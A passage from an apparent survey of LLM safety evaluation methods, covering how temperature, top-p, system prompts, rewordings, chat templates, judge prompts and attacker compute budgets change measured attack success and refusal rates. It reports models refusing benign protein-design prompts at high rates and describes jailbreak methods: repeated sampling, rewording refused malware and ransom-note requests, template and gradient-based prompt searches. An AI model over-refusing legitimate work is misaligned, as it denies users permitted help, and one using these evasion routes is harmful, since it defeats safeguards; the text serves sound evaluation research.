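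The results in the table also depend on the accuracy of the judge, a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Larsen compared its labels with those of a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on the responses of two of the four models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of responses, but because most responses were refusals, random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62. Larsen did not check either judge against human labels.

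The disagreements matter most for full compliance, the label that is most important in a safety test. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku marked as full compliance, the Llama judge marked 940, almost a third, as refusals. Larsen also recalculated the results using only the responses on which both judges agreed. Across all 20 samples, the share of requests with changed verdicts fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so much of the instability remained. The drop doesn't measure judge error exactly, because some of the discarded responses were truly borderline.

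Some of the changes are between refusals and partial answers. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across the 20 samples. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 11.4% figure is the most relevant to a tester who cares only about full compliance.

The instability was also concentrated in requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind, such as requests for passages of protected books. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label. The share was 22% for hacking requests and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. Reproducing a song lyric is a very different harm from giving weapons instructions, and a list with fewer copyright requests would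 probably show much steadier refusals.

Larsen also estimated how many samples a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses at 1.0, agreement rose to 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate how reliable small samples are, because the responses being checked are among the five that determine the majority. Agreement with the majority also isn't central to assessing misuse, because if a model refuses three times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal" even though an attacker would need only a few attempts to get a compliant response.

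The number of requests that ever succeeded is more relevant to misuse. At least one of the 20 responses was fully compliant in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%). Larsen estimates that the median request in this group would take two attempts to succeed. That estimate covers only requests that had already succeeded at least once in 20 attempts, so it leaves out most requests with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success per attempt.

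### Average failure rates at different temperatures

Three other studies looked at whether temperature changes the average rate, and they got three different answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers stress components to make hidden faults appear sooner. The adapted method stresses a model by repeatedly sampling responses, some of them at raised temperatures. In a first test on Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, failures rose slightly with temperature, from 5.5% of responses at zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

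The main test used 90 other prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and added three models: GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The failure rates of Gemma, GPT-4o and Qwen barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, but the rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%.

Most of the five-point fall in GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate at temperature 0.8 must have come from fewer incoherent responses rather than fewer unsafe ones. Broadwater counts any response as a failure unless the judge finds it both safe and coherent. At temperature zero, 6.1% of the model's responses were incoherent, 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% did not clearly refuse. Even if the harmful responses and unclear refusals had all disappeared at 0.8, the failure rate would have fallen by less than two points. Greedy decoding can trap a model in repetition, and some randomness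 can break the loop, which may have happened here.

The definition of failure affected the results more than temperature did. At temperature zero, Gemma's failure rate was 5.4% if only harmful responses counted as failures and 19.5% if responses without a clear refusal counted too. Depending on the definition, Gemma failed about 2.5, 4 or 11 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B.

Broadwater's main argument is that testing each prompt only a few times hides such differences. With three samples per prompt at temperature zero, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, which suggests they are almost equally safe. The labels from the 100-sample test would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS-20B about 0.92 under the same scoring rules, which give half a point to a response that neither clearly refuses nor does harm. But extra samples make an average more precise without pushing it up or down, and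 chance is unlikely to explain drops that large, so something besides the number of samples probably differed between the two tests. These scores are therefore weak evidence that repeated sampling changes the average, though it remains the only way to find requests that succeed occasionally.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on models whose refusals had already weakened. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B further on ordinary questions and answers, then tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Llama's average harmful-response rate was always higher at 0.7, while temperature had no visible effect on Mistral's.

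The Llama result is less certain than "always higher" suggests. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model that differed only in the training seed, which controls random choices during training. The five copies' ranges at the two temperatures overlapped heavily, so a team that trained only one copy might have reached the opposite conclusion. However, much of that overlap comes from differences between the copies. Comparing each copy with itself at the two temperatures would remove those differences and give a clearer answer.

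Changing the training seed, unlike changing the sampling seed, produces a different model and can have a large effect on the safety score. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama that differed only in training seed had harmful-response rates between 73% and 82% at temperature 0.7. Changing only the sampling seed usually has less effect on an average over hundreds of requests. If 440 independent responses each had a 75% chance of being harmful, the standard error would be about two percentage points, which is still enough to hide a small temperature effect in a single run.

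Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest increase in attack success in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to decide whether to refuse before the reasoning starts. They then varied the decoding settings for two of these models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Attack success generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, and temperature had the strongest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, attack success rose sharply in both models once the temperature passed 0.8.

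The size of that increase is uncertain because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have mislabeled some responses. When Chen and colleagues earlier compared four candidate judges, about 23% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini labeled successful attacks were unsuccessful according to the majority vote of all four. If it makes this mistake more often on the looser text that models write at high temperatures, some of the measured increase isn't real.

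### Top-k, top-p and their interaction with temperature

Top-k and top-p sampling behave differently when one token has most of the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a token that opens a refusal. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only that token, so the model always samples it. Top-k sampling with k = 20 also keeps 19 other tokens, however unlikely they are.

Lin and colleagues found that a deliberate search of Llama 3.1 8B's responses could find a harmful one for more than 90% of requests under top-k sampling, compared with 24% at the model's default top-p setting. These percentages give little indication of how often an ordinary user would receive a harmful response. They also come from a single model, and Chen and colleagues found that top-k and top-p had only mild effects on ordinary attack success.

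Top-p can also change the effect of temperature. Suppose the next token can begin either a refusal or a harmful response, and the refusal token's score is 2.4 points higher. The table shows the probability of the harmful token if the software applies temperature before top-p.

| Temperature | Without top-p | With top-p at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3.1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | 0% |
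| 0.9 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 1.0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The probability of the harmful opening rises smoothly with temperature without top-p, but with top-p at 0.95 it stays at zero until the refusal's probability drops below 95%, then jumps. Chen and colleagues normally test with this setting. If they kept it while varying the temperature, it could have contributed to the jump above 0.8, although requests with different scores would cross that threshold at different temperatures.

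A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the other settings. Larsen's models sampled from the full vocabulary, while Fraser and colleagues used min-p sampling, which removes every token with less than a set fraction of the leading token's probability. Their fraction was a tenth, so a token with a probability of 5% would be removed whenever the leading token had more than 50%. This would have removed many of the unlikely openings that a higher temperature makes more likely, which may be one reason their temperature effect was small or absent.

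Developers also recommend different settings for different models. Lin and colleagues list a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 and 1.0 for Gemma 3, so testing both at 1.0 puts Gemma at its default and Llama well above its own. In Larsen's data, verdicts at 1.0 changed on 23.6% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B. At the tested temperature closest to each model's default, the figures are 17.2% and 12.6%. The comparison at 1.0 is relevant to users who choose their own temperature, and the comparison near the defaults is relevant to those who don't.

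### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because they are based on different statistics. In the same model, a higher temperature can raise the any-of-K rate and the number of changed verdicts without changing the one-shot rate. Chouldechova's results for the 13B model and Larsen's results are therefore compatible, even though temperature seems to matter in only one of them.

The effect of temperature also depends on how often a model responds harmfully to begin with. If a model refuses nearly every request, a higher temperature has almost no harmful responses to take probability from, so the average rate of harmful responses can hardly fall and may rise. Chen's models had been trained to refuse, and the 7B model had an attack success rate of only 5.4% on plain harmful requests at its usual settings. Llama 2 13B already answered about a fifth of its requests harmfully, so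 decreases on some requests could offset increases on others. This doesn't explain every case, because Fraser's retrained Llama models already answered most requests harmfully and their rate still went up.

The requests also differ between studies. Larsen used plain requests, many of them about copyright, while the jump in Chen's results appeared on disguised ones. A disguise may make a model more likely to comply but not certain to, so the outcome would depend more on chance. None of these studies ran the same models on plain and disguised versions of the same requests across a range of temperatures, so they can't separate the effect of the disguise from that of the model.

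Incoherent text is harder to deal with because each study counts it differently, so the same output could raise the score in one study and lower it in another. Broadwater counts it as a failure. Larsen's judge must give it one of three labels, and the model looks safer if that label is "refusal". Chen and colleagues define attack success as a failure to refuse, which could include nonsense, although at least one of their judges is instructed to look for specific harmful content.

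Judge errors on incoherent text are especially damaging to any-of-K rates. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a one-shot rate rises by at most one percentage point. But over 49 attempts, a request that the model never answers harmfully has a 39% chance of at least one false success. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier had flagged some responses with no readable text, and they filtered these out. Chouldechova's replication used the same classifier at temperatures up to 2.0, where incoherent text is most likely, so the high-temperature end of its any-of-49 curve is less reliable than the rise at ordinary temperatures. Having people check the flagged responses would address this, and they could stop at the first confirmed harmful response for each request.

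The open-weight models in these temperature tests date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 20 billion parameters. The effect of temperature differed even between two sizes of Llama 2, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how it will affect a larger model released in 2026. A developer can measure the effect by sampling each request repeatedly at a few temperatures, including the default. If the developer also publishes the number of harmful responses to each request at each temperature, readers can calculate the one-shot rate and the any-of-K rate for any K up to the number of samples taken.

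## Experiments that vary wording, chat templates and system prompts

The system prompt, the chat template and the wording of a request are part of the model's input, so they affect its output probabilities, while temperature affects how the model samples from those probabilities. To measure how these parts of the input affect safety, researchers keep the meaning of a request fixed and change its wording or the text around it.

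### Four system prompts for one set of biology questions

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help with protein design, a routine part of drug research. Their prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a protein from a tightly controlled organism or toxin (dual-use). To check whether the results depended on the system prompt, they sent 36 of these prompts to five models under four alternative system prompts, with five samples each at temperature 0.7. The table gives the share of responses that were refusals.

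| Model | No system prompt | Model given a researcher's role | User described as a credentialed researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 |
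| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |

Across the four system prompts that Weidener and colleagues tested, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of this contrast comes from the last prompt, which tells the model to refuse when in doubt, although the paper at one point calls all four prompts neutral. Under the other three prompts, Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro never refused, so their rates varied less than those of the Claude models, while DeepSeek R1's rate varied by 10.6 points.

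The Claude models' refusal rates also could not vary much, because the models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four system prompts. Only the responses to benign prompts, a third of the total, varied. On those prompts, Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of the time. Most of the refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's service, so the experiment shows little about how the models would respond to a system prompt without the filter.

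Sonnet refused benign prompts most often when the system prompt vouched for the user. Weidener and colleagues say the confidence intervals for this 20-point rise do not overlap, but the published intervals (30.1% to 54.3% and 49.0% to 72.9%) overlap. Each interval is also based on only 12 prompts, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

One of the three judges nearly reversed the DeepSeek R1 result by labeling 58% of the responses it saw "non-responsive", although many were long technical answers. If that label counts as a refusal, R1 refused 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt, which would mean that the safety instruction reduced refusals. Weidener and colleagues excluded the label, and the rates became 15.0% and 31.1%.

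### Refusing legitimate work is a different outcome from doing harm

Refusing a benign prompt wastes a researcher's time and prevents no harm, so a refusal rate can't be used as a safety score. In the main RefusalBench test, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. Kimi refused more often, but Grok was far better at distinguishing dual-use prompts from benign ones.

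*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). It concludes that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That is somewhat too strong, since with 21 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. But the result counts against using refusal rates in place of measured harm.

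Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general willingness to refuse. If a model refuses a share $H$ of unsafe requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily.

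One experiment tested 13 models with system prompts that each stated one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each priority was written at three levels of detail and in three wordings. The priority had a much larger effect on $c$ than on $d'$. Average $c$ was 0.553 under the prompts that favored answering and 0.302 under those that favored refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts for all 13 models. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$ but had no reliable effect on $d'$.

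These units are easier to understand as refusal rates. With $d'$ at 2.4, close to the average in the study, a model with a $c$ of 0.553 refuses 74% of unsafe requests and 4.0% of safe ones. At a $c$ of 0.302, the rates are 82% and 6.7%. If a developer reported only the results for unsafe requests, readers would see that failures to refuse fell from 26% to 18%, but not that refusals of safe requests rose by two thirds.

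The method doesn't distinguish between responses that aren't refusals, so a clarifying question is counted the same as compliance. The judge was also weak, since one human rater agreed with its final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three newest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results depend mainly on the ten open-weight models.

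### Rewording the request

A tester can also keep the configuration fixed and express the same request in different ways. SORRY-Bench, first released in 2024, was an early systematic example. It has 450 unsafe requests and 20 linguistic variations, including changes of phrasing, dialect and format. According to Weidener and colleagues, these variations substantially changed refusal rates across models.

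Later experiments tried much smaller changes. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 randomly altered copies of each SORRY-Bench request, for instance by changing a few characters, and had the models generate one greedy response to each copy. Compared with a single greedy response to the unaltered request, attack success rose by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points in the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. Because decoding was greedy, the variation in responses came from the random alterations rather than from temperature, as it does in other experiments. To guard against judge errors, Vega and colleagues counted a request as a success only if the share of its 25 responses judged compliant passed a threshold set with the help of human labels.

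Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests for malicious software or related text that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but 27.7% of the original requests for GPT-4o and 31.8% for GPT-4.1 got at least a partial answer under some rewording. Those figures would have been about 67% and 74% if every rewording had been equally likely to succeed, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. Requests for the text of a ransom note succeeded in 16% of GPT-4o's runs and 24% of GPT-4.1's, while requests for malware code never did.

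Heverin's design probably overstates the effect of wording. Every request had been refused at the start, so any change could only be toward compliance. All 25 runs used reworded requests, so there is no comparison with 25 repeats of the original. Some rewordings also changed the request itself by asking for a more general or limited answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless requests, separates these cases more carefully. Its mildest rewordings keep every entity, event and action in the original, and the stronger ones drop one or more.

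Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these tests in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests in advance: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models received identical text at temperature zero. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful response.

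| Model | Original wording | Worst single version | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No version was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference: five decreases in harm and one increase, for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. For four of the five models, no other version's average rate was more than two points above that of the original wording. The last column is higher because different requests succeeded under different versions.

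Zhou and colleagues checked whether the extra successes were noise by sending the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in wording, but no request that had received a safe response received an unsafe one from either model. Larsen found that verdicts changed at this temperature, but used smaller models and a separate label for partial answers.

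Zhou and colleagues didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest gap, in their noise check. Under the Chinese translation, its refusals fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its harmful responses also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%, so more of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. They acknowledge that their 256-token limit may have cut some responses off before any harmful content appeared. Gemini's 12.9-point gap between its worst version and all five combined is therefore less certain than the gaps of 3.3 and 5.1 points for the two models they checked.

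Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. For between 6% and 18% of the safe prompts in a separate test, models answered the original wording but refused at least one other version. This suggests that models are generally inconsistent across wordings, and that testing only one wording can miss both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

On average, testing one version found 53% of the requests that failed under at least one of the five, and testing three found 85%. Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, so a more varied set would probably have exposed more failures, and each version would have found a smaller share of them.

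Wording can have a larger effect when the score measures answer quality. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst scores across their eleven wordings differed by 45.5 percentage points. They had limited success raising the worst score with existing prompting and training methods.

A model may also respond differently to a published wording than to a fresh paraphrase if the published wording was in its training data. Testers can check for this by keeping some wordings private.

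### The judge's instructions also have a wording

When a language model acts as the judge, rewording its prompt can change the score even if the responses stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. This 24-point range is twice the largest change that any single rewording of the requests caused in Zhou's experiment.

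*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) had several judge models score a fixed set of responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the scores, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The judges' temperature and prompt had negligible effects on average. This may not contradict the 24-point range, because a new prompt could raise some judges' scores and lower others', leaving the average unchanged.

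In any comparison in this section, a judge that recognizes harm less reliably in Chinese or in indirect answers can create a difference between wordings even if the model is equally harmful on both. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by comparing their judge with a human on 185 responses. Agreement beyond chance on harmful content was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text, so the judge was slightly less reliable on the reworded requests, but not by enough to explain the main result.

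### Chat templates

A template could affect safety because a model learns to refuse in a particular format. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the tokens that open the assistant's turn and found that a model's internal state at those tokens differs clearly between harmful and harmless requests. This held for models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. If refusals depend partly on these tokens, removing or changing them could weaken the refusals. *ChatBug* (2024) argues that the template is a common vulnerability because the model relies on a rigid format, but a user who knows the format doesn't have to follow it.

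Two studies changed the template during training. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained chat models further on harmless data such as mathematics problems, which can weaken their refusals. The safest combination was to leave a safety prompt out during training and add it when using the model, which made the loss of safety significantly smaller. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* trained models on another model's outputs with and without a chat template. With the template, both usefulness and attack success rose faster early in training.

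Both results come from changing the template during training, which produces a different model, so they don't show what happens when someone downloads a finished model and alters its template. Beyer and colleagues came closer with six set-ups, but these also varied the model's numerical precision and the filter on the attack's text. A cleaner test would send the same requests to one unchanged model with the correct template, a slightly altered template and no template, while keeping the system prompt and decoding settings fixed. It should also count incoherent responses separately, since a model without its template may write nonsense.

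### Estimating many configurations from a few responses

Testing every request under every configuration quickly takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose PromptEval, which tests a small fraction of the combinations and predicts the results for the rest. They built it for tests of ability, where a "prompt template" is the wording of the task around each question, not the chat template.

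The method starts from a table with a row for each of $I$ templates and a column for each of $J$ questions. Cell $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is to find the distribution of the row averages, where each average is the score a tester would get using that template alone.

The tester first chooses which cells to fill. At each step, the method picks a template with the fewest responses so far and then a question with the fewest, so that no row or column is neglected. It then fits a model in which every template has a strength $\theta_i$ and every question has a difficulty $\beta_j$:

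$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(\theta_i-\beta_j)]}.$$

This model lets the method use results from across the table to estimate each template's performance. If other templates did poorly on the questions a template happened to get, the model treats those questions as hard and raises the template's estimate to compensate. A tester can also supply features of the templates, such as numerical representations of their text, so that similar templates inform each other's estimates.

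For each template, the method then averages the observed results with the predicted probabilities for the untested questions:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{J}\left[\sum_{j\ \text{tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{untested}} \hat P(Y_{ij}=1)\right].$$

Sorting the $I$ estimates gives the median, the 5th percentile and any other quantile. Maia Polo and colleagues designed the method for cases where a tester can fill fewer than 5% of the cells. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it accurately estimated the quantiles across 100 templates from 2% of the table, the same number of responses as two ordinary evaluations.

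### Why rare harms are harder

In a safety test, the rows of the table could be system prompts or other configurations, and a 1 could mean a harmful response. Filling only part of the table works much less well when harmful responses are rare. Suppose a tester has 100 configurations and 400 requests and fills 5% of the table, or 20 responses per configuration. On a test of ability with 60% accuracy, each row has about 12 correct answers. If 2% of responses are harmful, each row has an average of 0.4 harmful responses, and about 67 of the 100 rows have none.

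A row with no harmful responses could come from a very safe configuration or a fairly dangerous one. A configuration whose true rate of harmful responses is 10% has a 12% chance of producing none in 20 responses. There is also a 6% chance that a configuration with a true rate of 2% produces two or more, giving an observed rate of at least 10%. The basic version of the model handles rows of zeros badly, because their best-fitting strength is minus infinity, which makes the predicted rate exactly zero. Using features of the configurations avoids this, but the estimate then depends on whether configurations with similar text are equally safe. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the truth as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but this offers little reassurance when the whole sample contains about 40 harmful responses.

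The formula also assumes that if one template is better than another for one question, it is better for all of them. Zhou's results don't fit this assumption well, because different requests succeeded under different wordings, and the verdicts were stable when two of the models received the same text again. PromptEval could still estimate a configuration's average rate reasonably well, since such exceptions partly cancel out over many requests. It is less suited to an attacker with one request, who wants to find a configuration under which that request would succeed.

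The method is more promising for models that often respond harmfully. At a harmful-response rate of 20%, each row in the example would have four harmful responses on average. A graded judge could also help, since PromptEval can use scores between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.3 is more informative than the label "harmless". For rare harms, a tester could use the small balanced sample to pick suspicious configurations and then run all 400 requests on each of those. A configuration with a 10% rate would then produce about 40 harmful responses, compared with 8 for one at 2%, which is enough to distinguish them clearly.

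### Whether the effects add up

PromptEval's formula has no term for interaction between template and question. Testers make a similar assumption when they change one configuration factor at a time and expect the effects to add up. Several of the results above suggest that this assumption is unreliable, since the same system prompt or wording can make one model safer and another less safe. Compared with no system prompt, describing the user as a credentialed researcher raised Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 80.6% to 87.2% and lowered DeepSeek R1's from 15.0% to 4.4%. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's harmful-response rate by 5.9 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.1.

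There is less evidence about interactions within one model. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the effect of more detailed instructions depended on the system prompt's priority. This interaction was statistically significant, but with 2.4 million responses, even a trivial interaction would be significant. Vega and colleagues found that random changes to the text sometimes added to attack success even when the temperature also varied. RefusalBench tested system prompts only at a temperature of 0.7, and Zhou tested them only at zero, so neither test can show whether a change in wording matters more at a high temperature.

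Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose a model gives harmful responses 2% of the time. Raising only the temperature increases the rate to 4%, and removing only the system prompt increases it to 20%. If the effects add in percentage points, doing both gives 22%. If they add in log-odds, the scale PromptEval uses, each change multiplies the odds and doing both gives 34%. A tester who measured 34% would report a strong interaction on the first scale and none on the second. A report should therefore give the rate for each combination, so that readers don't have to rely on the choice of scale.

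To find interactions, a tester has to run every combination of the factors. Two wordings, two templates, two system prompts and two temperatures make 16 combinations. With 400 requests and five samples each, that is 32,000 responses, compared with 10,000 for a baseline and four single changes. This is feasible, since Chouldechova and colleagues collected far more responses per model. But an interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice that of an average effect estimated from the same responses, so measuring it with equal precision takes four times as many responses.

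The same requests should appear in every combination of wording, chat template and system prompt, so that differences between requests cancel out. Experiments also need repeated samples to separate chance from real exceptions, and a second judge should score some responses from every combination. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) advises developers to evaluate the model, the prompt and the scaffold (the software that splits a task into several calls to a model) together.

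Testing the factors in combination matters most for open-weight models. In the example, a tester who changed one factor at a time would report a worst-configuration rate of 20%, but a user who both removed the system prompt and raised the temperature could see a rate of 34%.

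## Experiments that measure success against the attacker's budget

An any-of-10 rate allows every attacker ten attempts, but some attempts take far more computation than others. An attacker who pastes a request into a ready-made wrapper text only needs the model to generate one response, while one who uses the model's parameters to search for a better prompt may run the model more than a hundred times before requesting that response. Allowing both attackers ten attempts therefore gives the second a much larger compute budget.

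*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's budget in computation rather than queries. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ FLOPs to process or write $L$ tokens, so a 250-token response from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs). One step of the parameter-based search tests 128 candidate texts of about 100 tokens each, which takes about 210 TFLOPs. Ten such steps take about as much computation as 500 plain responses.

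### Responses, computation, money and time

Counting responses suits a hosted service, where the provider can limit or ban accounts that send too many requests. It leaves out any work the attacker does elsewhere, such as testing prompts on a downloaded model. Counting FLOPs includes that work too, and the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Money allows hosted and private computation to be compared on one scale, but the figure changes whenever a provider changes its prices. Expert time accounts for the skill needed to devise an attack, which the other units leave out.

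Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs can be converted to time, energy or money by a constant factor, so a ranking by FLOPs also holds for the other three. This works only if the same factor applies to the whole attack. An attacker who buys responses at a company's list price and runs the search on a home computer pays a different price per FLOP for each. A search whose steps must run in sequence also takes longer than the same computation done in parallel. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation.

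In the study, running ten steps on each of 200 requests on a single graphics processor took up to an hour for the attacks that needed less compute and between three and ten hours for the parameter-based attack. Even the parameter-based attack therefore took at most three minutes per request. Differences in FLOPs at this scale can rank attacks, but they would hardly deter anyone who can rent a processor for a few hours.

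### Building a risk-compute curve

The tester sets a limit of $\lambda$ steps per request. At each step the attack sends a prompt, the model responds and a judge checks the response. The trial stops at the first harmful response or at the limit. For each $\lambda$, the tester then calculates the share of trials that succeeded and the average computation per trial:

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{\#\{i : t_i \le \lambda\}}{n}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_n}{n}, \qquad K_i = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{s_i}.$$

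Here $n$ is the number of trials, $t_i$ is the step at which trial $i$ first succeeds, and $s_i$ is the number of steps it runs before it succeeds or reaches the limit. Step $t$ uses $c_t$ units of computation, and $K_i$ is the total for trial $i$, which includes all $\lambda$ steps if the trial never succeeds. Plotting $R$ against $C$ gives the risk-compute curve, which is a robustness curve with computation as the attacker budget.

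Suppose a test has four requests and each step uses 10 TFLOPs. Three requests succeed, at steps 1, 2 and 4, and the other never does.

| Steps allowed | Requests that succeeded | Average computation per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 TFLOPs |

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize the curve in two ways. The first is the compute to 50% risk, the average computation at the smallest limit where at least half the requests succeed:

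$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

In the example, the average compute used is 17.5 TFLOPs. If the attack never reaches a 50% success rate, the value is infinite. The average understates the compute an attacker needs to have available, because successful trials stop early. To reach 50% in the example, the attacker must be prepared to use up to 20 TFLOPs on every request.

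The second summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the average computation at the highest step limit:

$$AE = \frac{1}{C_{\max}}\int R\,dC.$$

Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of about 9.1 and an average efficiency of 0.33. As written, the formula yields an average success rate between 0 and 1. But the published values are in risk per TFLOP and run from 0.0005 to 0.06, so they must have been divided again by computation. They are best read the way Ehghaghi and colleagues describe them, as the risk an attacker gains per unit of computation.

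### The four training stages of Tulu 3

The study covers ten models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. It uses 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with ten random seeds and at most ten steps per request. Llama 3.1 8B is the judge. The template attack inserts the request into randomly chosen ready-made texts. The rewriting attack has a second model reword the request after each refusal. The gradient attack is the parameter-based search described above, so it works directly only on models whose parameters the attacker has.

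Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. All four versions have the same number of parameters, so their size can't explain a difference in the budget an attacker needs.

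The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded within ten steps, with the compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs, in parentheses.

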